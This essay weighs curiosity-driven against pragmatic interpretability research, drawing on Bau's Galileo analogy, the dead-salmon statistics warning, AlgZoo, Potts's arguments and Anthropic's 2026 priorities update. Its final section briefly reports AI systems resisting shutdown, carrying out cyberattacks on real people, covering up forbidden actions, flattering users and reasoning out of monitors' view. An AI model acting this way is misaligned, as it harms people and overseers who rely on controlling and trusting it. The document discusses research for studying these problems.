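At a workshop in December 2025, the organisers asked David Bau for his opinion of Google DeepMind's position. Bau had helped develop ROME, the method for editing facts in GPT-2. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers with a story about Venetian glass.

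Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of glassmakers on the island of Murano, who were producing lenses for spectacles around 1600. In 1609, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own, and soon improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships long before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter and the shadows of craters on the Moon. These observations changed how people understood the universe.

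Bau thinks language models offer a similar opportunity. People have had only one clear example of rational thought, their own, and now they have another that they can take apart and inspect. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

A reader objected in the comments on Bau's post that Galileo had long been concerned with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added more about Copernicus's theory to the post, and said he did not mean to recommend "idle random musings". Galileo's example therefore supports curiosity about a well-chosen question, such as whether language models use the same mechanism for questions and clefts, but it does not show that research without a question is equally productive.

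Bau divides his lab's work into detecting deception in AI, expanding what people understand, and studying thought scientifically. He considers expanding what people understand the most important, ahead of pure science, and recommends a study by Schut and colleagues as an example. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists the same study among its best cases of practical research, because the team extracted new chess concepts from an AI system and taught them to human players. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, at least when people can use the knowledge they gain.

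Their remaining disagreement is about what researchers owe people outside the field. In a one-sentence reply to Bau, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that foundational work may eventually lead to actions, but says the field should explicitly consider how its insights matter to outsiders. The paper calls exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward" and doesn't require every study to have an application, but it says the field as a whole should keep track of what its findings let people do.

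Practical tests should also appeal to researchers motivated by curiosity. If they act on a finding and get the result they expected, they have better evidence that the finding is true of the model and not a product of their method.

### Is understanding valuable in itself?

Defenders of curiosity often claim both that understanding a language model is worthwhile even if nobody ever uses the knowledge, and that the knowledge will turn out to be useful in ways nobody can foresee. Bau's story mainly supports the first claim, since Galileo gained knowledge of the planets.

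A lack of applications is not evidence against that claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents the subject of a sentence will be satisfied with a correct answer. The answer does have to be correct, though, and a wrong explanation can be just as satisfying.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction needed when running many statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability has the same problem, since feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They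 want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. This advice matters most to people who study models out of curiosity, because they have no application whose failure could reveal a mistake.

Some people also think that neural networks are too complex to explain. Potts (2025), who worked on the filler-gap study, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain.

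Researchers can build a network without understanding it. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents small networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they did not fully understand one with 432 weights. Their standard of full understanding is strict, but the language model pythia-1b has over two million times as many weights as the 432-weight network.

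This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely, but less so for someone with a narrower question. Boguraev and colleagues could test whether a direction worked for both questions and clefts while leaving almost everything else in Pythia unexplained. A curious researcher has good reasons to seek either a full understanding of slightly complex models or a partial understanding of very complex ones, though Hilton argues that ambitious researchers have put too little work into the first compared with the second.

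The fact that knowledge is valuable in itself doesn't settle how much of it a company or public funder should pay for. A linguist and a safety researcher can agree that the filler-gap result is interesting and still disagree about whether the next year of work should go to a similar study or to detecting deception.

### Can anyone predict what will be useful?

The claim about unforeseen uses is easier to test against history, and Potts makes the broadest case for it. He lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. People once mocked neural networks, too. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years.

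These examples prove that research that looks useless can become useful, but not how often it does, because people remember number theory and forget the subjects that were never applied. Another commenter observes that curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. If nobody can foresee a discovery's uses, they can't foresee its harms either, so the atomic bomb is an example unlikely to reassure a sceptic.

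Potts also cites the influence of induction heads on state-space models and an improvement in how transformers represent word order. Early transformers gave each position in the text an absolute label. By studying what these models had learned, researchers identified the limits of this scheme and designed others that helped models handle much longer texts. Potts argues that this case counts against the view that making models bigger will beat any improvement based on human insight, because adding more of the old labels wouldn't have solved the problem.

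However, he defines interpretability broadly, to include any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. Some of that analysis presumably began with a practical problem, such as models doing badly on long texts. This work is good evidence that analysis helps engineers, but weaker evidence that research with no practical aim does.

Potts is more sceptical about interpretability's value for safety, and in August 2025 he thought it still had no clear success there. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. As far as the public knows, no study of its internals helped to find the cause or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

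The work on Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind's team presented as a model of pragmatic research a few months later, comes closer to the kind of success Potts was looking for. It also partly supports the defenders of curiosity. According to the same post, the project began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey's team often explores a question for weeks before finding a practical test. He finds such tests useful for confirming a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way.

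Nanda and colleagues think this works for Lindsey's team because its members have unusually good judgement and are often the first to study a new model, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. Nanda's group doesn't expect most researchers to be in that position. The caution is reasonable, but like the two-week limit, it rests on the experience of a few teams. Better evidence would come from following many projects of both kinds, including the failures, and counting how many led to something other people used, though neither side cites such a count.

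In the meantime, the uncertainty is a reason for researchers to pursue different kinds of work. Potts suggests that even people who would rather build better models than wait for theories should hope that others are developing them. Google DeepMind's team agrees, so its dispute with Bau is largely about how many people should do each kind of work.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team published a similar one. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly followed a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

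One reason to study a model's inner workings is that reading what it writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simple approach that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown works only if the model writes down the considerations that matter. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need for methods that inspect activations directly.

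Another reason is that researchers have more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led it to do so. They also need to explain the causes to the public. The team also hopes to anticipate how training will affect future models' behaviour.

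The old plan had also proved difficult, but the team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which is the approach behind natural language autoencoders. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitoring its models, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Most of these reasons concern what Anthropic needs now and have little bearing on whether full understanding would be worth having. Only the difficulty of the old plan is a reason not to pursue full understanding. The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from their training. It has also begun to describe their thinking at levels other than individual components.

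An 18-month limit doesn't necessarily exclude research that began without a practical aim. ROME appeared a year after the proposal that feed-forward layers work as memories. But a team that chose projects by their expected usefulness could easily have skipped the earlier research, which had no stated practical use.
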